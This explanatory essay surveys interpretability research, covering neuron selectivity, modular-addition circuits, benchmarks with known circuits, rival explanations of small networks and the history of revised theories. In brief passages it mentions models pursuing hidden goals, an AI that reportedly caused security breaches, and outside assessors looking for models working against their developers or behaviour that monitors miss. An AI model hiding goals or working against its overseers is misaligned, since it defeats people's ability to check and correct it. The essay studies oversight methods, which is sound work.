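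The router may also make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, the neurons there will seem to specialise in legal text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The replication didn't include this check for the model that Tigges's team used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

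### Testing descriptions of neurons

Even if a model uses only a few neurons strongly, those neurons might be impossible to describe. Tigges's team therefore traced which earlier neurons made a given neuron fire and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team also analyzed random directions as a baseline, much as Zhou's team had done for AlexNet.

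AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** a language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation:** a model predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Where the neuron fires strongly, putting these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
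- **Writing:** a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles the text that activates the neuron. A description such as "Colorado" could score well without distinguishing Colorado from Utah. The writing test shows that a description captures something that excites the neuron, but extreme inputs may be a poor guide to ordinary ones, as the generated images for InceptionV1 showed. The simulation test is the most informative, since the description has to predict activations well enough to restore the model's performance. But it covers only strong activations, and over a quarter of the repairable damage remained.

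All five members of the team work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so benefits if models turn out to be easy to understand. One of them is Cammarata, whose essay made the same case more boldly. But other groups have found similar results. Arora and colleagues work at Transluce, a research organisation, and Stanford University, and Shone and Dunlap did their research through a fellowship at Anthropic, the company that did most to popularise sparse autoencoders.

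### One job per neuron, many neurons per fact

Researchers disagree about neurons partly because they define "one job" differently. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several criteria, including whether a neuron fires on related inputs, whether it reliably detects a concept and whether it plays a single causal role. A neuron can meet one criterion and fail another. The Llama neuron for "John", for example, responds to unrelated inputs but has the same effect on the output each time.

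Using a causal criterion, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. That figure is a share of the occasions on which a neuron fired, not of neurons, so a single neuron might still add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them, so a description of what a neuron adds is useful beyond the neuron's own layer.

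The 2026 results support a limited version of the one-neuron theory. In recent transformer language models, an MLP neuron that fires strongly usually has one or a few main effects that a short description can capture. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons do have several unrelated functions. The results don't extend to weak activations or to the individual numbers in the residual stream.

These experiments count against the theory that each concept has its own neuron, since a rule of grammar depended on about 100 neurons and changing a fact usually involved many. The results are closer to Barlow's groups of cardinal cells than to the mother cells in Lettvin's story. But Barlow expected only a few cells to be active at a time, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons active at once.

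The results also don't necessarily hold for other kinds of network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, the directions in which activations vary most explain the network's behaviour more completely than its neurons do, and are easier for people to interpret. Zhou's team found the neuron for beds in the same network, so a neuron can have a clear and important role even when other directions describe the network better.

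## Systems whose workings are known or fully checkable

When two methods disagree about what a neuron in AlexNet or Llama does, it is hard to tell which one is wrong, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can instead test the methods on a system they already understand, usually because they built it, and see how often the methods are wrong. Some networks are also small enough to check completely, by running every possible input or listing every possible explanation.

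### A microprocessor treated as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. It has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, and engineers understand it at every level. Another team had already reconstructed its wiring from microscope photographs, accurately enough to simulate every transistor. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip perform three "behaviours": starting up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

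They first removed transistors one at a time, as in an ablation study. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and a different set of games would probably have singled out different transistors, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

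Next, Jonas and Kording measured tuning curves, which show how a cell's activity changes with some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line. For each transistor, they compared how often it switched on with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors switched on much more often at a particular brightness, but none of the five they show is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. They suspect that these patterns reflect different stages of a game, since both the picture and the chip's activity change from stage to stage.

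They also summarised the activity of all the transistors with six signals. Some closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important, but finding them reveals little about how the chip computes.

The measurements were all correct, and the mistakes would have come from the labels a researcher put on them. Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from chips to brains, and they think removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Still, if removing a transistor damages only one of three behaviours, that is weak evidence that the transistor is specialised. The evidence for AlexNet's bed neuron is better, because what the neuron responded to matched what its removal damaged.

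### Addition on a clock face

A small network trained on arithmetic is more like the networks in dispute. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, and much later learned to add the rest. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking.

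The team concluded that the network adds by rotating around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the method works as follows.

1. Place each number *n* at the point (cos 30*n*°, sin 30*n*°). This puts 10 at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 at (0, 1).
2. Add the two angles, using the formulas cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The results are 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
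3. Score every possible answer by the dot product of its point with (0.87, 0.5). The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours. The network therefore uses five circles, on which adding 1 means moving 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps of 1/113 of a turn. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with 14 steps, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn, but −0.99 on the circle with 35 steps. If all five circles count equally, that wrong answer totals about 1.4, while the right answer totals 5.

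The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. The five frequencies (the numbers of steps) appear directly in the network's weights, and a formula based on rotation explains 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The cosine and sine of the summed angle are directions in the space of MLP activations, and most neurons use a single frequency. In this network, both the theory of directions and a mild version of the one-neuron theory hold.

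### Clocks and pizzas

Within months, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that a similar network behaved differently. The paper called the rotation method the clock algorithm and described an alternative, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles and needs no multiplication.

For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at an angle of 15°. Doubling that gives 30°, the angle of the answer, 1. The average for 11 and 2 is (0.68, 0.18), also at 15°, and 11 + 2 is also 1. The averages for pairs with the same sum all lie on one line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the circle into slices. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The averages for 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 are both at the centre, although the answers are 2 and 4. A network can make up for this by using several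 circles.

Unlike a clock network, a pizza network should be less confident the further apart the two numbers are on the circle, because their average is closer to the centre. Zhong's team found this pattern in a network whose attention was fixed to weight the two numbers equally. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the output scores, and the clock formula 75%. In an ordinary transformer, confidence depended much less on the distance. Other networks seemed to run several algorithms side by side.

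This was evidence against universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar mechanisms. If universality fails even for addition, we may learn little about one language model from an explanation of another.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) partly defended universality by revising the clock algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argued that both algorithms are versions of a more general one, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. This description fits all the networks they studied, though a description this general is also easier to satisfy.

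Several of the same researchers then downloaded the networks that Zhong's team had released as examples of the clock and the pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reports that the inputs to the neurons formed nearly the same disc in both, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that the clock, as Zhong's team described it, doesn't occur naturally. The circles and frequencies from the original account have held up, but the step that combines the two numbers is disputed, even though the account had passed ablation tests.

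The algorithm identified in the 2023 network correctly predicts what the network does with whole numbers, but not with unfamiliar inputs. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) gave the network inputs that lie between whole numbers. Ideal rotation arithmetic would turn a tiny circle of inputs into another circle. The network typically turned it into an ellipse about two to two and a half times as long as it was wide, and for 1% to 21% of inputs, depending on the frequency, it also mirrored the circle. The network still answers all 12,769 whole-number sums correctly, and the distortion was almost unrelated to its confidence.

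Networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing them with a mathematical tool designed for addition. If numbers wrap around at 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. Multiplying 2 by 4 then means adding their exponents, 2 and 4, which gives the sixth power, 1. Analysing the network in terms of these exponents again revealed a few clear frequencies. As with black and white discs in Othello, the representation had looked complicated because researchers were looking for the wrong feature.

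### Networks compiled from programs

Researchers worked out the addition algorithm by studying trained networks, so they could still be wrong about it. *Tracr* (2023) avoids this problem by converting a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers then know the right explanation in advance and can test whether their methods recover it.

Compiled networks, however, are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero and none of their features are in superposition, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. Gupta's team therefore trained new transformers to compute in the same way as the compiled ones. During training, they repeatedly replaced part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. The training objective favoured networks whose output then changed as the program predicted, and penalised any effect on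 the output from parts that should have no role. This produced 86 small transformers with known circuits and fairly natural-looking weights.

The team used 16 of them to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections directly, clearly beat subnetwork probing, though the two had looked about equally good in an earlier comparison. That comparison relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may have been wrong or incomplete.

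*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) breaks down the errors of three methods on these 16 networks. The table gives the average number of errors per network. (The number of missed connections for EAP follows from its other figures.)

| Method | False connections added | True connections missed | Share of errors that are misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 81% |
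| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.54 | 1.65 | 75% |
| EAP | 0.85 | about 2.2 | 72% |

These methods more often leave out parts of a circuit than include false connections. Someone who used an incomplete circuit to decide which part of a model to monitor would overlook any route missing from it.

The correct circuit for an ordinary model is unknown, so researchers usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, as Arora's team did with the circuits for verbs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that this score can rank a worse circuit above a better one, both in controlled tests and among circuits of equal size found by the same automatic method. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies also keep all the outgoing connections of the parts they select, including ones the method never identified, which can make a circuit look better than it is.

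### Thousands of explanations for one network

All of this assumes that a network has one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

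There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to check whether only the first is on, then whether only the second is. Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. If the network uses the first method, for example, something inside it should represent "both are on".

Méloux's team searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they started from the network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps, or 45,543 across all the circuits. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each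 algorithm.

The totals overstate the number of distinct explanations, because the team counted the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so many explanations can fit them all. But other networks had the same problem. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the second search, and none had exactly one interpretation in the first. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

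One response is that several explanations are fine if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That is reasonable for editing a model, but less so for finding out whether it is pursuing a hidden goal, because two explanations could fit every test so far and still differ on whether it has one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, and in their experiments it did not single out one explanation.

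### How far the error rates carry over

A circuit-finding method that misses two connections per network on InterpBench could miss fewer in a large language model. Gupta's team found that their training method left the networks with unusually small gradients, the measure of sensitivity that several circuit-finding methods rely on. Some of those methods may have done badly for that reason alone, and might do better on ordinary models.

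Méloux's team found more rival explanations in bigger networks, which have more parts to build them from. But the number fell when the team trained networks on several logical tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. A language model has far more parts and far more tasks, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. InterpBench can't settle this because each of its networks does only one task and has too few features to show superposition. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) states that there is no known established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so researchers can't measure the error rate in such models directly.

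The percentages therefore don't apply to larger networks, but the same kinds of error probably occur in them. Damage to one behaviour is no better evidence of a specialised part in a larger network, and an explanation that passes every test may still not be the only one. If a method fails on a small network, its defenders need to show why it should work on a large one.

### Networks trained to be readable

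Another approach is to build language models that are easier to check. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

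The team tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes (neurons or other single channels) and nine connections. An early layer computes two numbers, one that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. Removing everything outside the circuit left performance on the task nearly intact, while removing only the circuit severely damaged it.

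A circuit for nested lists gave stronger evidence, because it predicted mistakes nobody had noticed. The model chooses whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose it writes two brackets whenever the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens scores 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. If the same list is 40 tokens long, the score falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly write one. An extra open bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake. The complete model made both errors. An explanation that merely fitted the original examples probably wouldn't have predicted them.

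However, these are favourable cases. The team chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly interpretable. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both simplicity and ability, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones, and hope instead to build an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, from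 2020.

It is still unclear whether ordinary models use similar circuits. To investigate, Gao's team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. Like other steering experiments, this doesn't show that the ordinary model normally closes quotations by the same steps. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The team also found that both kinds of model have trouble predicting mostly the same tokens. That is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since a token can be hard to predict however a model works.

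## How the theories spread, and whether past revisions justify doubt

A theory can become popular without passing many tests. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar in December 2025 for papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found two from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. Only three papers from before 2022 used the phrase or something close to it, and they meant other things by it.

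These numbers measure the use of a phrase, so a paper arguing against the hypothesis counts as much as one relying on it. Lee's team also sorted dozens of papers by how they treat the hypothesis. A paper can appear in more than one row of the table.

| What the paper does with the hypothesis | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Assumes it to justify a method | 38 |
| Gives supporting examples | 11 |
| Discusses its limitations | 7 |
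| Gives counterexamples | 6 |
| Assumes it to derive other theory | 5 |
| Gives theoretical support | 4 |
| Tests it statistically | 2 |
| Studies when it holds | 1 |

The methods in the first row are mostly linear probes, sparse autoencoders and steering. That row also includes the paper by Chanin and colleagues that described absorption, so even people who find faults in dictionaries often start from the hypothesis.

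Lee's team worries that this creates an illusion of theoretical support. A study of deception in a middle layer might cite a theorem about the last layer and an experiment on gender, neither of which applies. If the hypothesis turned out to be false for deception in that layer, the study's measurements would still be valid. But its choice of a linear method would no longer be justified, and nobody would know whether a non-linear method would have worked better unless someone had also tried one.

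Methods can also make a theory look better supported than it is. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder already assumes that features are linear and seldom active. The TopK and JumpReLU versions add the assumption that a feature's activity is rarely both small and important. An autoencoder returns a list of directions for any network, even one with random weights, so each new paper that finds directions this way is not a separate test of whether features are directions.

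### What the grandmother cell did for neuroscience

The idea of the grandmother cell also spread with little evidence behind it, although few scientists believed in it literally. According to Barwich, the term caught on in the 1970s because it connected three lines of research, which showed that cells respond selectively, that cells with similar responses cluster in particular regions, and that responses become more specialised at later stages of processing. The term also gave people something concrete to look for when recordings from single cells had stopped producing dramatic discoveries. It sharpened the debate about whether the brain's wiring is innate, since nobody could be born with wiring for their own grandmother.

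Some people kept the idea of a grandmother cell because they had nothing better. Barwich quotes Hubel and Wiesel on what might lie at the end of the visual pathway: "we doubt there is such a cell, but we have no good alternative".

Barwich calls the grandmother cell a failure, but she doesn't think an experiment refuted it. Neuroscientists mostly stopped talking about it. She thinks the problem was that it described an outcome without a mechanism, and that nobody settled what it covered. For example, it was unclear whether the cell should respond to the smell of grandmother's house as well as to her face, or whether it should respond to other people's grandmothers. A researcher who found a very selective cell could therefore call it a "grandmother cell" and not ask how it became selective.

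One answer is that cells learn associations. Barwich describes a cell that responded to Bill Clinton but not to other American presidents. When patients saw pictures that blended Clinton with George Bush, such cells responded according to which man the patient reported seeing. This is hard to explain with a theory in which signals only travel upwards from edges to faces, because two people can look at the same blend and see different men.

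The favoured term is now "sparse coding", which means that each thing activates a small group of cells and each cell responds to several related things. It has overtaken "grandmother cell" in Google's counts of words in books. Barwich suggests that the older idea obscured alternatives like sparse coding. This is plausible but hard to establish, because we can't observe how the field would have developed without that idea. She also notes that neuroscientists' views changed as they became able to record from many cells at once, so better equipment might have displaced the grandmother cell regardless of how people talked about it.

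Superposition may turn out to have a similar history. It gave researchers a reason to build sparse autoencoders, which they used to find that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. That finding holds whether or not neurons in image networks contain extra, hidden features.

### Famous examples and commercial interests

Each of these theories has a famous, easily understood example, such as the Jennifer Aniston cell, king and queen, or the Golden Gate Bridge. Barwich writes that science writers quickly connected the Jennifer Aniston cell with grandmother cells. However, Quian Quiroga's team put "not 'grandmother-cell' coding" in the title of one of its papers.

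Famous examples are seldom typical, and they show only that something can happen, not how often it does. Word vectors often get the relation between king and queen wrong, and Anthropic's team had picked the Golden Gate Bridge feature as an easy case.

Companies now also have a lot of money at stake in these theories. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, where Cammarata works. Sam Altman and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

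Even so, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess OpenAI's models from within the company. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Another of the four is Transluce, where part of the team behind the small neuron circuits works.

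Goodfire gains if people believe networks are readable, but its claims don't simply follow commercial interests. Anthropic is an investor, yet Goodfire's work on neurons challenges the dictionaries that Anthropic made popular. Commercial interest is a good reason to want replications by outsiders, such as inneratom-ai's, but it doesn't justify assuming that a result is wrong.

### The argument from past failures

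Many explanations of neural networks have needed revision, so one might expect the present ones to need it too. Philosophers call this kind of argument the pessimistic induction. Its best-known source is Laudan (1981), *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, which argues against the view that a scientific theory's success is a sign that it is at least roughly true.

Laudan's main example was the ether, a substance once thought to fill space and carry light. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory predicted, surprisingly, that the shadow of a round disc would have a bright spot at its centre, and observers found the spot. Laudan judged the nineteenth-century ether theories more successful than the atomic theories of the time, even though atoms exist and the ether doesn't. He listed eleven other successful theories whose central concepts, in his view, referred to nothing, including phlogiston (a substance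 that burning was supposed to release) and caloric (a fluid of heat). He guessed that for every successful theory that was right about its basic entities, about six other successful theories were wrong about theirs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes two ways philosophers read the argument. On one reading, most successful theories of the past were false, so most present ones probably are too. On the other, the examples of successful but false theories show that success alone is not a reason to believe a theory. The second reading is more useful here because it raises the question of how strongly passing a particular test supports a theory.

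Interpretability researchers have also revised claims that had evidence behind them. OthelloGPT seemed to represent the board non-linearly, the sentiment neuron seemed to be where a network stored sentiment, and neuron 55 seemed to detect cats and cars.

In most cases, though, the evidence was much weaker than Fresnel's bright spot. Someone looked at strong activations and named what they had in common, or a program answered analogies under a rule that excluded the most likely wrong answers. Explanations that predicted something surprising have held up better so far. The "mine" and "yours" account of Othello predicted which moves would change after an edit, and the account of nested lists predicted two mistakes that nobody had noticed. Successful predictions don't guarantee that an explanation is right, since even the well-tested account of modular addition is partly disputed.

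Peter Lewis objected in 2001 that a long list of successful but false theories doesn't show that success is a bad test of truth. The encyclopedia gives an example in which one theory in 50 is true, every true theory succeeds, and only 5% of false ones do. Out of 1,000 theories, all 20 true ones succeed, and so do 49 of the 980 false ones. True theories are so rare in this example that only 29% of the successful theories are true, even though success is a good test.

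Interpretability researchers can measure how good a test is with control comparisons, so they don't have to guess from the history. As an invented example, suppose that half of 1,000 explanations are right and that all the right ones pass a test. If half of the wrong ones also pass, 500 of the 750 passing explanations are right, or 67%. If only 5% of the wrong ones pass a stricter test, 500 of 525 are right, or 95%. The old failures are most useful for showing which tests wrong explanations can pass. Label scores, for instance, are weak evidence by themselves.

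### What survives a revision

A common reply to Laudan is that theories rarely disappear completely. In 1900 the mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out that Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, although their interpretation changed. Poincaré thought Fresnel was right about the relations that the equations express. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos later argued more broadly that scientists tend to keep the parts of a theory that produced its successes and drop the rest.

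Much of the record in interpretability fits this reply. In modular addition, the circles and frequencies survived, but the account of how the network combines the two numbers has been overturned or is at least in doubt. Levy and Goldberg's equation for word2vec doesn't depend on whether analogies work. Li's team was right that OthelloGPT keeps track of the board and wrong only about the form of the representation. Neuron 55 fits less well, because little survived beyond the observation that it fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and if the new account is right, the explanation changed completely.

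Laudan had anticipated this reply. He argued that if a test supports only some parts of a theory, passing the test gives no reason to believe any particular part, including the deep ones people care about. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, adds that we pick out the "good" parts of old theories with hindsight, by checking which parts we still believe, and that someone in 1850 could not have done this for the ether.

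Psillos answers that scientists can sometimes identify which parts of a theory are responsible for its success without knowing the next theory. Einstein knew, independently of his own theory, which part of Mercury's orbit Newton's law of gravity explained. Interpretability researchers are better placed than most to do this, since they can remove or replace one part of an explanation at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested one part of their helix this way, using a control with scrambled numbers, but few explanations have had every part tested.

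A theory hasn't really survived if it has been narrowed until it no longer rules anything out. Barwich complains that defenders of grandmother cells keep adjusting the definition to fit new observations. The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis has the same risk, but the revised claim about Othello avoids it.

### Whether better methods break the pattern

Another reply is that present theories rest on better evidence than old ones did. The encyclopedia describes a version by Ludwig Fahrbach, who estimated that scientific output doubles every 15 to 20 years. By his estimate, the theories on lists like Laudan's come from the first 5% of all scientific work, while the best theories of the last 50 to 80 years have hardly changed.

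This version of the argument doesn't apply well to interpretability. Lee's team counted 612 papers, 73% of them from 2025. Most of the work is new, as Fahrbach would predict, but researchers have had only about a year to find errors in it, rather than 50 years, and even less time to find errors in the 2026 results on neurons.

Brad Wray objects that scientists in 1950 or 1890 could have said the same about the recent theories of their own day, and would have been wrong. This has happened several times in interpretability in little more than a decade. Researchers expected the generated images of 2017 to improve on looking at photographs and the dictionaries of 2023 to improve on looking at neurons, and Cammarata's tools are the newest in this series.

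Still, some methods have clearly improved. Bau's team measured what Szegedy's team had judged by eye, and researchers now compare trained networks with random ones, repeat training from different starting points, and try their methods on networks with known circuits. Each of these checks catches a mistake that earlier work could not have caught. They are a better reason to trust a claim than the age of a theory or the number of papers, because they count only for claims that someone has checked this way.

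Researchers don't agree on how to score methods, which makes it harder to say how far they have improved. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, says there are no accepted measures of whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful. It also warns that researchers have trouble telling a real account of a network's computations from a story people have imposed on it.

The philosophy chapter *Realism* makes the more basic complaint that people who use the pessimistic induction discount the evidence for present theories without looking at it. That complaint is fair for a single claim.

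A claim's own tests are better evidence about it than the fate of other claims. The record matters most where those tests are missing.

### Which claims get retested

A list of famous reversals is also a biased sample, so it can't give a failure rate. Moti Mizrahi made this objection to Laudan and picked 40 scientific theories at random from a list of 124. He classed 72% as accepted, 15% as abandoned and the rest as still debated. These figures don't settle Laudan's question, which was whether accepted theories are true, since phlogiston theory was also once accepted.

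Nobody has drawn a random sample of claims about neural networks, so the known reversals could overstate or understate how often such claims are wrong. Famous claims attract people who want to overturn them, and a reversal is easier to publish than a confirmation, so a list of reversals will make the field look worse than it is. But most dictionary entries and neuron labels have never been rechecked, and their error rate could be higher than that of the famous claims. Nobody has counted the retests either, so ten reversals could have come from twelve retested claims, which would be alarming, or from two hundred, which would not.

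Later work can undo a reversal. In 2013 single neurons seemed no more meaningful than random directions. In 2017 they seemed clearly better, by 2023 many researchers had given up on them for dictionaries, and in 2026 they came back into favour. A list of failed theories drawn up in 2023 would have included the idea that single neurons are meaningful. Laudan's list is more settled than any list for interpretability can be yet, because nobody expects theories like phlogiston to return. If the V-shape account of neuron 55 fails, one of the best-known reversals will need correcting.

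Stanford's version of the pessimistic argument fits this history better than Laudan's. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later replaced theirs, even though their evidence supported it equally well. In Othello the missing idea was to label pieces "mine" and "yours", and in modular multiplication it was to count in exponents. The measurements were sound in both cases. This history should weaken any argument that an explanation must be right because nobody can think of another. Stanford's critics reply that the replacement needn't be very different from the original, and in Othello the two were similar.

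### What researchers conclude for their own work

In a May 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott drew a pessimistic conclusion from several methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed, including feature visualisation and sparse autoencoders. They think the underlying mistake is expecting a system as complex as a large network to reduce to mechanisms that a person can follow. They would rather work from the top down, with patterns of activity spread over many neurons.

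Their list of disappointments is open to the objection that the failures were hand-picked. Their argument from complexity doesn't depend on the list, and it gets some support from the largest Gemma 3 model, which needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for each token. But the argument is more convincing against a complete explanation than against useful partial ones, such as the small circuits for verbs. The top-down methods they prefer also mostly look for directions in activation space, so those methods rely on one of the theories that the record calls into question.

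Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now picks concrete safety problems, measures progress on tasks with a checkable result, and tries simple methods first. Nanda's cool response to Cammarata's essay in 2026 fits this approach. A team that works this way needs less confidence in any theory of representation, because a probe that catches harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows why it works. But such a probe may fail on requests unlike the ones in its tests, and without a theory it is hard to predict when.

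Others still want a full explanation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, defended the ambitious goal in December 2025, days after Nanda's team had announced its change of course. Cammarata's 2026 essay is the most optimistic. He thinks networks looked messy because researchers were using bad tools, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson Hendrycks and Hiscott draw from the record.

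Part of this disagreement is about how good an explanation has to be. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* quotes Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". A rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but guaranteeing that the model is safe would need a far more exact one. A record full of partly right explanations is therefore discouraging mainly for people who want that guarantee.

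According to the same work, these explanations cover a model, but people deal with systems that add tools, instructions and often other models. A group of agents can also behave in ways that no study of one agent would reveal. OpenAI's assessments combine interpretability with other methods. Goodfire will look inside the models. Apollo Research will examine training data, test results and records of internal use for signs that models are working against their developers. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
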